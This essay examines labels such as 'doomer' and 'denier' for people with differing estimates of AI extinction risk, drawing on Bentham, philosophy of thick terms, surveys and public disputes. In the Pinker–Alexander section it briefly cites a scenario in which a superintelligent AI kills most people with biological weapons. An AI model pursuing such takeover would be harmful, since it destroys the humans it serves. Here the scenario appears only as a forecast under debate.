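# Names for people who worry about AI risk and for people who do not

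## What people disagree about, and how a name can take sides

People who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end or permanently cripple humanity go by several names, and so do people who think this unlikely. Some of these names only describe a belief, while others also imply praise or blame for the person who holds it. For example, if a computer scientist thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, one newspaper might call her a doomer, another might call her someone worried about AI, and a third might just report her estimate.

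Readers of the three newspapers learn different things about the scientist. Those who read "someone worried about AI" learn that she is worried, but not whether it is about unemployment, surveillance, or extinction. Those who read the figure learn what she believes, which she could confirm or correct, but not whether she is worried or wants new laws. "Doomer" is vaguer about her belief, since people use the word in several senses, and it makes her sound as if she expects the worst, though she estimates that survival is four times as likely as extinction. People who call someone a doomer usually also think less of them for their belief.

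### Four questions in one dispute

Existential risk from AI, or AI risk for short, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Its permanence distinguishes it from the risk of an ordinary disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the immediate severity of a catastrophe from its effect on humanity's future, and adds that people could permanently lose meaningful control over their affairs through slow institutional change, without a catastrophe.

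Forecasters' answers depend heavily on which of these outcomes they have in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record of prediction, gave it 70%. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and asked about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The "concerned" group, all experts in relevant fields, put it at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. So a forecaster can, without contradiction, expect AI to kill people and think it very unlikely that AI will wipe out humanity.

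A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their stated probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at 0%. People often give the number without a date or a definition of the outcome. The date alone can matter a great deal, because even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

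A 2023 survey of AI researchers did specify the outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but not a date. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

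Even a well-defined p(doom) settles only part of the dispute. People can disagree about how capable AI will become, how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, how much anyone should worry, and what governments and companies should do. People with high concern think AI risk deserves serious worry and burdensome precautions, and people with low concern disagree, but people within each group differ on the other questions.

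Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. Those last two shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, and neither "doomer" nor "denier" fits them.

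People who give the same estimate can also differ in how much they worry. Critics whose view appears in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. A person could make this complaint about priorities at almost any p(doom). People with similar estimates can also favor different policies. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have mentioned figures of about 10–25% and continue to build the technology, while the imaginary scientist with her 20% might want to ban it.

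One argument for using a single name for the whole bundle is that experts' answers cluster. Field found that those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think the risks are overstated, to trust that a misbehaving system can be switched off, and to want AGI sooner, while those who expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own tend toward the opposite answers. But the clusters are loose, so someone who guesses a person's policy views from her p(doom) will often guess wrong. Field linked two beliefs at any correlation of 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Also, only about one in ten of the experts Field approached replied.

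Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, and looked for the premises at the root of each disagreement. On existential risk, 40.1% of these root disagreements concerned causes and effects, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% current facts and 11.1% values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure.

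Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and speakers tend to leave their values unstated, although Koçak and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the unstated premises. If the result is even roughly right, a name that suggests bad values or a refusal to face known facts is wrong about the source of most of the disagreement.

### Description, evaluation and epistemic implication

The descriptive content of a label is what it conveys about a person that both sides could check, such as a belief or an estimate. Its evaluative content is the praise or blame that comes with it. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can both fit a man who spends little and saves the rest, and two relatives who agree about every entry in his accounts may still disagree about which word to use. (The words are not exact synonyms. "Stingy" leans toward a man who will not spend on other people.)

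Labels for opinions often also have an epistemic implication, which is a suggestion about how well the person reasons or handles evidence. "Skeptic" and "denier" can both describe someone who does not accept a claim, but a listener will usually picture the skeptic as weighing the evidence and finding it too thin, and the denier as refusing evidence that ought to convince anyone. "Stingy" has no such implication, since a miser may reason well. Epistemic implications can be flattering or insulting, and they matter especially in a dispute over forecasts, where much of the argument is about how well each side reasons.

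### Bentham's question-begging names

In *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham divided names for conduct and motives into three kinds. Neutral names, such as "desire", "labour" and "habit", describe a thing without approval or disapproval. Eulogistic names, such as "industry", "piety" and "generosity", add general approval, and dyslogistic names, such as "lust", "avarice" and "prodigality", add general disapproval. According to Bentham, a speaker uses the neutral name for a man he cares nothing about, the eulogistic name for a man of his own party, and the dyslogistic name for a man he wants others to despise.

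Bentham classed the use of names that praise or blame as a form of begging the question, an old fallacy in which a speaker assumes the point he is supposed to prove, as when someone says that opium causes sleep because it is soporific. Aristotle had listed the fallacy, but Bentham thought he had missed the most effective way to commit it, which is with a single word. Bentham called such names "question-begging appellatives".

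A speaker who uses a loaded name openly asserts something about a person or thing. The name then "slips in another proposition" about the same subject, namely that people generally approve or disapprove of it, that it deserves this, or both. That second proposition usually needs proof, but the speaker offers none, and the listener tends not to notice that any was needed.

In the sentence "Doomers want to halt AI research," the explicit claim is about policy, and anyone can check it by asking the people it describes. But the word "doomers" also implies that their fears deserve no respect, which is much of what people disagree about. A listener who answers "No, most of them only want it to go more slowly" corrects the policy claim but leaves that judgment unchallenged. "AI risk deniers oppose regulation" contains a similar unstated judgment against people with low concern.

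Bentham thought that using a loaded name was a fallacy only when the name slipped in a claim that was untrue and that nobody could prove. By that standard, "denier" would be fair if the evidence for AI risk were conclusive, but a speaker would first have to show that it was, and could not do so by using the word.

Bentham's example of "improvement" and "innovation" helps explain why such names are hard to challenge. In his day "innovation" had come to mean something both new and bad. An opponent of reform who attacked an "improvement" under that name would seem to contradict himself, so he called it an "innovation" instead. It was hard to accuse him of misusing the word, because its derivation implied only newness, and the measure was new. Someone who calls the scientist a "doomer" is hard to fault for a similar reason, since the scientist does think doom is possible.

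Often there is no neutral word to use. Bentham observed in *A Table of the Springs of Action* that people seldom mention a motive without some interest in having their hearers approve or condemn it, so a language collects few neutral one-word names for motives. Money was his example of a subject with many words of both praise and blame. People who stand to gain when a wealthy man spends will praise spending and find harsh words for saving, and people who stand to gain when he saves will do the reverse, which is how saving comes to have flattering names like "thrift" and "frugality". The explanation applies fairly well to AI, where many of the people who most often have reason to name the two sides belong to one of them.

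In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham also suggested replacing a loaded word with a two-word phrase. He wrote "sexual desire" for "lust" and "pecuniary interest" for "avarice". "High concern" and "low concern" follow the same approach. They are longer and duller than "doomer" and "denier", so a speaker who is rushed or angry has little reason to prefer them.

### Where the evaluation lies

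Bentham's remedy works only if a writer can separate a word's description from its judgment. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is possible for thick terms, which describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, an entry by Pekka Väyrynen, traces the label to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). "Selfish" is a standard example. People who call an act selfish are normally criticising it, but a bad act is selfish only if the person put herself ahead of others to some significant degree. "Good" and "bad" are thin terms, with little or no descriptive content. Some thick terms apply to reasoning, such as "open-minded" and "gullible".

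Some philosophers deny that a thick term's description can be separated from its evaluation. They argue that an outsider who did not understand what people admire in courage could never work out from a description alone which new acts count as courageous. If "doomer" works this way, no neutral phrase would pick out exactly the people whom speakers call doomers. Someone who wants a neutral label can still group people by their beliefs and accept that the group will be slightly different.

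Philosophers also disagree about how a word conveys an evaluation. On the most widely accepted account, the evaluation is part of the word's meaning, as the description is. Brent Kyle defends this view in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, arguing that many thick concepts, perhaps all, entail an evaluation. This account explains why "That was cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction.

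Väyrynen (2012), in *Thick Concepts*, defends the rival account, that speakers convey the evaluation by using the word even though it isn't part of the word's meaning. Everyone knows that people who call things cruel nearly always disapprove of them, so speakers can take the disapproval for granted, and it becomes a topic only when somebody objects. In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Väyrynen supports this account with the example of Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic* who is contemptuous of justice but is plainly arguing about the same thing as the people who admire it. This suggests that speakers can share a word without sharing the attitude that usually goes with it.

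A shift in tone does not always support Väyrynen's view. "Frugal" is normally praise, but it becomes a criticism when applied to someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a defender of the standard account can reply that the word keeps its favorable meaning while the speaker means something else by it in that case. Linguists have more precise tests than this, and the answer may differ from word to word.

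Which account is right affects how someone can reply to a label. Suppose a listener who finds the scientist's 20% reasonable hears her called a doomer. If contempt is part of what "doomer" means, the listener would be right to reply that she is not a doomer, because her estimate is not contemptible. If speakers merely convey contempt by using the word, the listener can agree that she is a doomer and object to the speaker's attitude. Väyrynen's account also makes it easier to see how a group might reclaim a hostile name by adopting it, because the name would convey contempt only as long as listeners had reason to expect contempt from the people who use it.

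## What "doomer" means and who gets called one

People used the word "doomer" about oil before they used it about AI. In the mid-2000s, members of internet forums discussed "peak oil", the point at which world oil production would begin an irreversible decline. Those who expected industrial society to collapse as a result were called doomers, and many used the word for themselves. Some stored food or bought farmland.

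The word later reached a much wider audience through a joke on the message board 4chan. In 2018, users there were turning "boomer", short for baby boomer, into a family of cartoon characters with rhyming names. That September they added the Doomer, a chain-smoking man in his twenties who has decided that nothing will get better and has stopped trying. His pessimism is general and isn't based on a particular forecast about oil or anything else.

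By about 2020, people arguing about climate change were using "doomer" for someone who thinks it is too late to prevent catastrophe. The word is usually a criticism, often from people who are also alarmed about the climate but worry that doomers will stop trying to protect it. In April 2024, the Harvard Gazette urged readers in a headline to forget "doomers" because warming could still be stopped.

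The word spread to discussions of AI around 2022 and 2023, as chatbots turned AI risk from a niche subject into news. In March 2023 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published the essay "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)", whose title treats being a doomer as a matter of degree. That makes sense if the word describes how likely someone thinks catastrophe is, but not if it describes fatalism, since giving catastrophe a one-in-three chance doesn't make a person partly resigned to it.

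### Plausible, probable or inevitable

"Doomer" can mean someone who holds any of three beliefs about AI. The mildest is that an existential catastrophe is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came close to endorsing this in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A stronger belief is that catastrophe is highly probable but still worth trying to avoid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known person who holds it. The strongest is that catastrophe is inevitable and trying to prevent it is futile.

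Some of these beliefs are much more common than others. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. If "doomer" means someone who finds catastrophe plausible enough to act on, the word probably covers at least half the field, so it isn't much use for telling AI researchers apart.

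Far fewer people think catastrophe is highly probable. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the highest 5% of answers were 70% or higher. It is hard to name a prominent person in the AI debate who thinks catastrophe is inevitable and nothing is worth trying.

Yudkowsky has perhaps come closest to fatalism. On April 1, 2022, he published a post announcing, half in jest, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail at making advanced AI safe. But by dignity he meant whatever raised the odds of survival, however slightly, and he urged readers to keep working on that. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional, and they call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building it, which a fatalist would consider pointless.

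Someone with a high p(doom) may despair, but resignation doesn't follow from the estimate. About eight billion people are alive today, so a policy that lowered the chance of extinction from 95% to 94% would save 80 million of them in expectation, as many as a policy that lowered it from 5% to 4%.

The climate meaning of "doomer" doesn't fit most of the people whom others call AI doomers. Critics of climate doomers usually say that they discourage action, while critics of AI doomers more often say that they demand too much of it, in the form of regulation, pauses and bans. A reader who knows the word from climate politics could easily mistake an AI doomer who is lobbying Congress for someone who has given up.

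The word "doom" adds to the confusion because it implies certainty. A doomed ship is sure to sink, but someone who states a p(doom) of 20% means that catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening.

People also use "doomer" more loosely for anyone who expects AI to ruin artists' livelihoods, or for anyone gloomy about technology in general. This last use is inaccurate too, because many people who fear extinction from AI are enthusiastic about most other technology.

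### How officials and executives use the word

David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X on August 9, 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. In the post, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said doomers had expected a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Sacks observed that the leading models instead performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another, though he added that this could change.

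That is a reasonable way to test a forecast, but accepting the forecast isn't the same as believing in AI risk. A person could expect a rapid take-off and think it will go well, or expect slow progress among many competing companies and think people will gradually lose control of their affairs. Evidence against a rapid take-off should lower the p(doom) of someone whose fears depend on one, but it has much less bearing on fears of a gradual loss of control.

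By November Sacks was instead using the word for an organized interest with money to spend. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind a $1 billion campaign to turn the public against AI. The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's warning about the "military-industrial complex". In his account, members of the public who dislike AI are the doomers' dupes. Evidence about donors and budgets could show whether such a campaign exists, but not whether the donors are wrong about AI.

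Journalists have also stretched the word. When Fortune (2026) covered Sacks's complaints about pessimism in January, it described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that AI without constraints will eventually do humanity more harm than good. Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment and loneliness, but nothing worse, could hold that view.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used "doomer" in a similarly broad way on the No Priors podcast, in an episode dated January 8, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models*. Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'* quotes his complaint that respected people had done damage by painting a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". Tom's Guide took him to be talking mainly about warnings of unemployment, though the last two phrases suggest extinction. TechSpot described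 his targets as "AI skeptics, haters, and doom-mongers", groups that have little in common. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, for example, are severe critics of the AI industry who reject both "doomers" and "boosters".

Huang's view of these people's motives seems to have softened, or at least he later expressed it more kindly. In January, according to Tom's Guide, he thought they did not have society's interests at heart. In a spring interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, he said that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help but that their predictions will backfire (Ma, 2026). Climate scientists similarly criticize climate doomers for the effects of their gloomy talk.

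Some executives who take AI risk seriously also reject the word. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the *Big Technology* podcast in July 2025 that it made him angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. His father had died of an illness that became much more treatable a few years later, and he said he understood very well what faster progress could do for people. He objected to what the word implied about his attitude to technology, but did not deny that AI was dangerous. The probabilities he has mentioned for catastrophe make him a doomer in the mildest of the three senses.

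In January 2026, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* advised readers to avoid "doomerism". He used the word both for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, which he associated with sensational social media accounts and with demands for extreme measures on weak evidence. The second meaning is independent of how likely someone thinks catastrophe is, so it could apply to one person with a p(doom) of 25% and not to another. It openly states the word's implication that doomers reason poorly, which is fairer than leaving readers to infer it. But readers who use "doomer" for anyone worried about extinction may still take the criticism to apply to everyone with high concern.

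Amodei has since moved closer to the policy he resented hearing attributed to him. By October 2026, as Alexander noted, AI companies' warnings had come to include calls to "pace the frontier", or coordinate to slow AI progress. The phrase comes from an essay on Amodei's website.

### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that the two companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Five days later the posts had 169 million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Amodei responded that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building AI.

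News outlets used different names for Coxon. An Associated Press story, which ran in Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), called him a researcher and an "AI insider" and otherwise used his own words to convey his views. The Information's headline, *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, used an older word than "doomer", one that refers to what a person announces. Coxon had announced a danger of doom, but "doomsayer" also brings to mind a man on a street corner with a placard, and Coxon had spent three years helping to build the technology he was warning about.

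Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, used "whistleblower" in connection with Coxon and reserved "AI doomers" for the people whose accounts spread his posts in the first few minutes. Ough defined them as people who argue that "we face a high risk of AI-induced extinction". This is one of the clearer definitions in the press, and a reader can check it against what someone has said, but it leaves open how much risk counts as high. According to paddo, Anthropic's alignment lead put the chance of extinction this decade at more than 10%. That would be an outrageous risk for an airliner or a bridge, but as a forecast it could still mean that extinction is unlikely in that period.

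Ough was describing an argument by Parker Thayer, a researcher who thought the episode was the start of a well-funded publicity campaign for regulation. Thayer pointed out that the doomers and the AI companies share backers. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund much of the work on AI risk, have both invested in Anthropic. According to Ough, they say they wanted to help steer a company that promised to be more careful than OpenAI. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the episode a "psy op".

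In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) replied that industry insiders and political groups with their own interests were promoting such accusations, but conceded that many well-funded groups do publicize AI risk. Alexander offered a better test of whether companies invented the fears, which is to look at people who don't stand to gain from them. He argued that experts with no ties to the large companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. If he is right, "doomer" in the sense of a paid or captured advocate fits only a small share of the people called that.

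A month later, on October 8, the magazine Quillette used the word in the headline of an interview with the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). According to its summary, Kaplan explains "where real risks lie", so he also thinks AI has risks, and "doomers" in the headline must mean people who fear a particular kind.

### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

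In the autumn of 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued in public about whether AI might wipe out humanity. Alexander, irritated by some of Pinker's posts, challenged him to a public debate on September 20. Pinker declined in an open letter six days later, saying that debates reward showmanship. Alexander answered with his own letter on October 6, and Pinker published a much longer essay on November 23.

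Whether Alexander is a doomer depends on which of his statements one consults and on what the word means. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. The higher figure comes from the 2023 essay on why he was less of a doomer than some people. The lower one comes from *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026), a list of his views that he posted in June after someone had misinterpreted them. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in Rand's voice that summarizes both men's arguments, gives Alexander's estimate as 25–30%.

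At any of these figures, Alexander is a doomer if the word means someone who thinks catastrophe is plausible enough to act on. He isn't one if it means someone who thinks catastrophe is highly probable, let alone inevitable, because he considers survival two to four times as likely as extinction. According to Robbins, Alexander wants limits on computing power and hopes that alignment research, which is about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, will succeed. He thinks the alternative is a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

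Alexander also fits the looser senses of "doomer" only partly. He comes close to what Sacks meant, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, which Pinker quotes, a superintelligent AI fills the world with factories and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. On policy, Alexander is closer to Pinker than the label suggests. According to Robbins, both men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

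Much of Pinker's case rests on distinguishing AI safety from AI doom. He accepts that AI has real dangers and proposes safeguards such as making companies liable for the harm they cause, but he rejects the prediction that a superintelligence will exterminate humanity. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most "doomer scenarios" preposterous, beginning with one in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. In Robbins's summary, Pinker also thinks that AI's dependence on people for chips and electricity is insurance against an apocalypse, and he dismisses numerical estimates like Alexander's as "moods with decimal points".

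This distinction is a useful reminder that someone can work on AI safety without expecting extinction. It is less useful for describing people like Alexander, who want safety research largely because they think extinction is possible. They would say Pinker has separated safety research from the danger it is meant to prevent. Pinker and Alexander disagree about how AI might behave and how much power people will give it. Pinker thinks people will keep control of what AI depends on, while Alexander, as Robbins tells it, thinks they will hand it over.

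They also disagree about what intelligence is. Pinker argues that the scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow into omniscience. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human level. He reminds Pinker of a 2022 debate about language models that could not add one trophy to two. Pinker had guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes. GPT-4 did not make that one, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion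 of fluids. This is a strong reply to the idea that AI will stop improving soon, but it does not by itself show that a more intelligent AI would want to kill anyone or be able to.

Alexander also objects to how Pinker treats the people he disagrees with. In posts that Pinker quotes, Alexander accuses him of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Alexander does not include "doomer" in these complaints, and he had used the word in a title about himself. Pinker answers that he admires Alexander and has never called him names, and that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

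Pinker's principle is sound, and his phrase "doomer scenarios" is aimed at the scenarios, but "doomer" is a word for a person. The phrase suggests the kind of scenario a doomer would come up with, which brings in the character of whoever believes it. "Extinction scenarios" would have identified the same ideas without doing so. Alexander's criticism was more personal. He wrote that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels, and he called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

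## Is "doomer" an insult or a description?

Scott Alexander put "doomer" in the title of an essay about himself, while Dario Amodei was angry when people called him one. Both men take the danger seriously, so they seem to disagree more about what the word implies than about AI. In 2023, people on forums that regularly discuss AI risk, many of them worried about it themselves, argued over whether to stop using the word.

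### The case against the word

People who wanted to drop "doomer" complained that it turns a belief into an identity and encourages people to form tribes. They also objected that outsiders chose the word and often use it to mock, and that nobody agrees on what it means.

The complaint about identity begins with the fact that "doomer" is a noun. Someone who says that the imaginary computer scientist "puts extinction at 20%" reports a conclusion that she drew from evidence and could revise, while someone who says that she "is a doomer" describes what kind of person she is. If new research persuades her to lower her estimate to 2%, she has changed a number on the first description, but on the second she has left a group, and any friends who belong to it may find the change strange. Even a colleague's surprise at her p(doom) puts some pressure on her to conform.

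The investor Paul Graham gave a reason to expect this to harm her thinking in his 2009 essay "Keep Your Identity Small". He suggested that arguments about politics and religion go nowhere because people treat their views on these subjects as part of their identity, and he advised letting as few things into it as possible. Psychologists have run experiments on whether a noun is enough to have this effect.

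One complaint about labels like "doomer" is that they create tribes, because naming one group soon produces a second group of people who are not in it. People's estimates of AI risk already tend to resemble their friends' estimates, and a name makes these clusters easy to point to. People then start discussing those who make the arguments instead of the arguments themselves, which are harder to dismiss.

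*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a similar process in the quarrel between researchers who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination, and those who fear losing control of future systems. When people sort themselves into two camps, they stereotype each other more easily and are less likely to notice anyone who shares views with both. Less sorting leaves more "surprising validators", people who help each group understand the other. A severe critic of AI hype who also feared extinction could be one, because her fellow critics would know she wasn't easily impressed by technology. If they started calling her a doomer, they might no longer find it surprising that she agreed with the other camp.

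The complaint that "doomer" is mocking is partly about manners, since in most other disputes people would consider it hostile to insist on a name that a group did not choose and has mostly not adopted. The rhyme with "boomer" makes this worse because "OK boomer" dismisses older people's opinions as not worth answering. But the word has not always been used as an insult, since peak oil doomers had used it for themselves.

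Even people who know the subject well disagree about what "doomer" means. When one of them asked around at a party in 2023, some thought it meant someone with a p(doom) of about 80% or more, and others thought it meant anyone who considered the problem worth worrying about, even at 5%. Still others meant a circle of researchers around MIRI. Speakers can avoid the ambiguity by defining the word, but other people can still use it to mock.

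### Why some people keep using it

One good reply from defenders of "doomer" was that many people who used it meant no harm. In 2023 it was common at Constellation, an office in Berkeley where many AI safety researchers work, and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for much of their research. People there used it for a recognizable set of views, much as an economist might call a colleague a Keynesian.

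A related reply was that these speakers often used "doomer" for a combination of three beliefs, and that "pessimist", the obvious substitute, conveys only the first. The beliefs were that catastrophe is likely, that AI will have little effect on the world until it is already very dangerous, and that powerful AI systems will pursue their goals in a highly rational way. The last two help explain the first. If AI becomes dangerous suddenly, people get little chance to learn from small failures, and if it pursues its goals relentlessly, a slightly wrong goal could be enough to cause disaster. "Pessimist" also fits people like Emily Bender, who expects AI to do a lot of harm but scorns the idea that it will exterminate anyone.

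Somebody proposed "MIRI-style pessimist" instead. That term describes people who hold all three beliefs and isn't derogatory, though it is longer. It doesn't fit Alexander or the many others who worry about extinction without accepting all three beliefs, but neither does "doomer" in this narrow sense.

Another reply was that every name for a group simplifies, so "doomer" is no worse than "rationalist" or "effective altruist". But members of those movements chose the names themselves, and the names refer to broad outlooks that people don't usually revise from month to month. "Doomer" refers to an estimate of extinction risk, which ought to change whenever there is important news about AI.

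Some people doubted that words matter much. They blamed social media, where people write for followers who already agree with them, and thought the same tribes would form whatever anyone called them. They may be right about the main cause. But avoiding a word is easy, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is small.

A critic of the movement gave the defense of "doomer" that is hardest to answer. He argued that people with high concern about AI risk spend tens of millions of dollars a year on advocacy, and anyone who wants to discuss that needs a name for them. They tell him that "AI safety" now covers other people with other aims, and that "doomers" is rude. He chose the rude term over the inaccurate one and promised to switch as soon as they agreed on a name.

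In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that people who warned about superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI and other companies, and so sped up what they feared. He says that opponents coined "AI Doomers" and that many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive. He regrets being rude, but he too uses the term because he knows of no other "clear, short name".

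This is a reasonable excuse when writing about a political movement, but a weaker one when writing about a person, since a writer can report that Yoshua Bengio puts the risk at 20% without giving him a label. The demand that "they" agree on a name also assumes that they are a group that could agree on one. A reader who replied to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objected to its talk of a single doomer movement, and thought it natural that people who were only now starting to pay attention to AI would react in different and partly incompatible ways.

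### The search for another name

According to Landau-Taylor, most of these people first called themselves advocates of "AI safety". When others with smaller worries than extinction adopted the phrase, the original group switched to "AI alignment", then abandoned that too after outsiders adopted it.

*Alignment and Safety, Part One*, whose author was a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, gives a different account. In it, people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 partly because it was broad enough to include problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, which made their own subject more respectable. Some of them later regretted the dilution and popularized "AI existential safety". If this is right, nobody stole the name from the group, which had deliberately shared it and later wanted it back.

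"Alignment" has always meant more than preventing extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used "value alignment" for the general problem of giving AI systems the values that people hold, which matters even when no lives are at stake.

The meaning of "AI safety" is still unsettled. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad conception of the field, which covers harmful consequences of AI in general, with definitions that prioritize catastrophes. Bristow and colleagues object to reserving "safety" for extinction, because that implies that biased police software is not a safety problem for the people it harms. The term has also become politically contentious. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* reports Sun's view that David Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen have managed to tie AI safety to "woke" politics, and that journalists borrow their language to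 mock people who believe in existential risk. Partly for this reason, some people now say "AI security" instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to solve the problem of dilution with the term "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is hard to apply to work such as making chatbots more polite. MIRI (2023) published a post about "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with "alignment" in brackets to explain the new term. A popular account that posts memes about AI risk also uses the name, but the term never caught on more widely.

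"Notkilleveryoneism" is probably not used more widely in part because it is a joke, and few people would want to use it when testifying to a Senate committee. It also implies that everyone else doesn't mind if AI kills everyone, which is unfair to people who think the danger is imaginary. And it is inaccurate for many people with high concern, who fear that AI will take permanent control but think it might well leave some or most people alive.

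Later suggestions were names for people, such as "AI prepper", which Nevin Freeman settled on after looking for an alternative to "doomer". A prepper is someone who stores food and fuel in case society collapses, as some peak oil doomers did. But most people who are highly concerned about AI want to prevent a catastrophe rather than get through one, and stockpiling would not protect anyone from human extinction.

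In the discussion of *What's in a Name?*, the post's author preferred "AI strategist", arguing that it would give the public a better idea of what Bengio and Yudkowsky believe than "pessimist" does. It is hard to see how, since a strategist is someone who makes plans, and Jensen Huang surely has plans for AI too. One reader, who called himself an AI optimist, complained that the post bordered on insulting people who disagreed with it, and added that its author would no doubt rather be called a "strategist" than an "extremist". The author also considered "risk mitigator", which at least mentions risk, but found it unwieldy. That term is also flattering, because it implies that the risk exists and that the person is reducing it.

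There is still no agreed name, though the critic asked for one in 2023. Any successful name would have the same problem as "AI safety", because people with other concerns would have a reason to adopt it.

### Trying the word out in sentences

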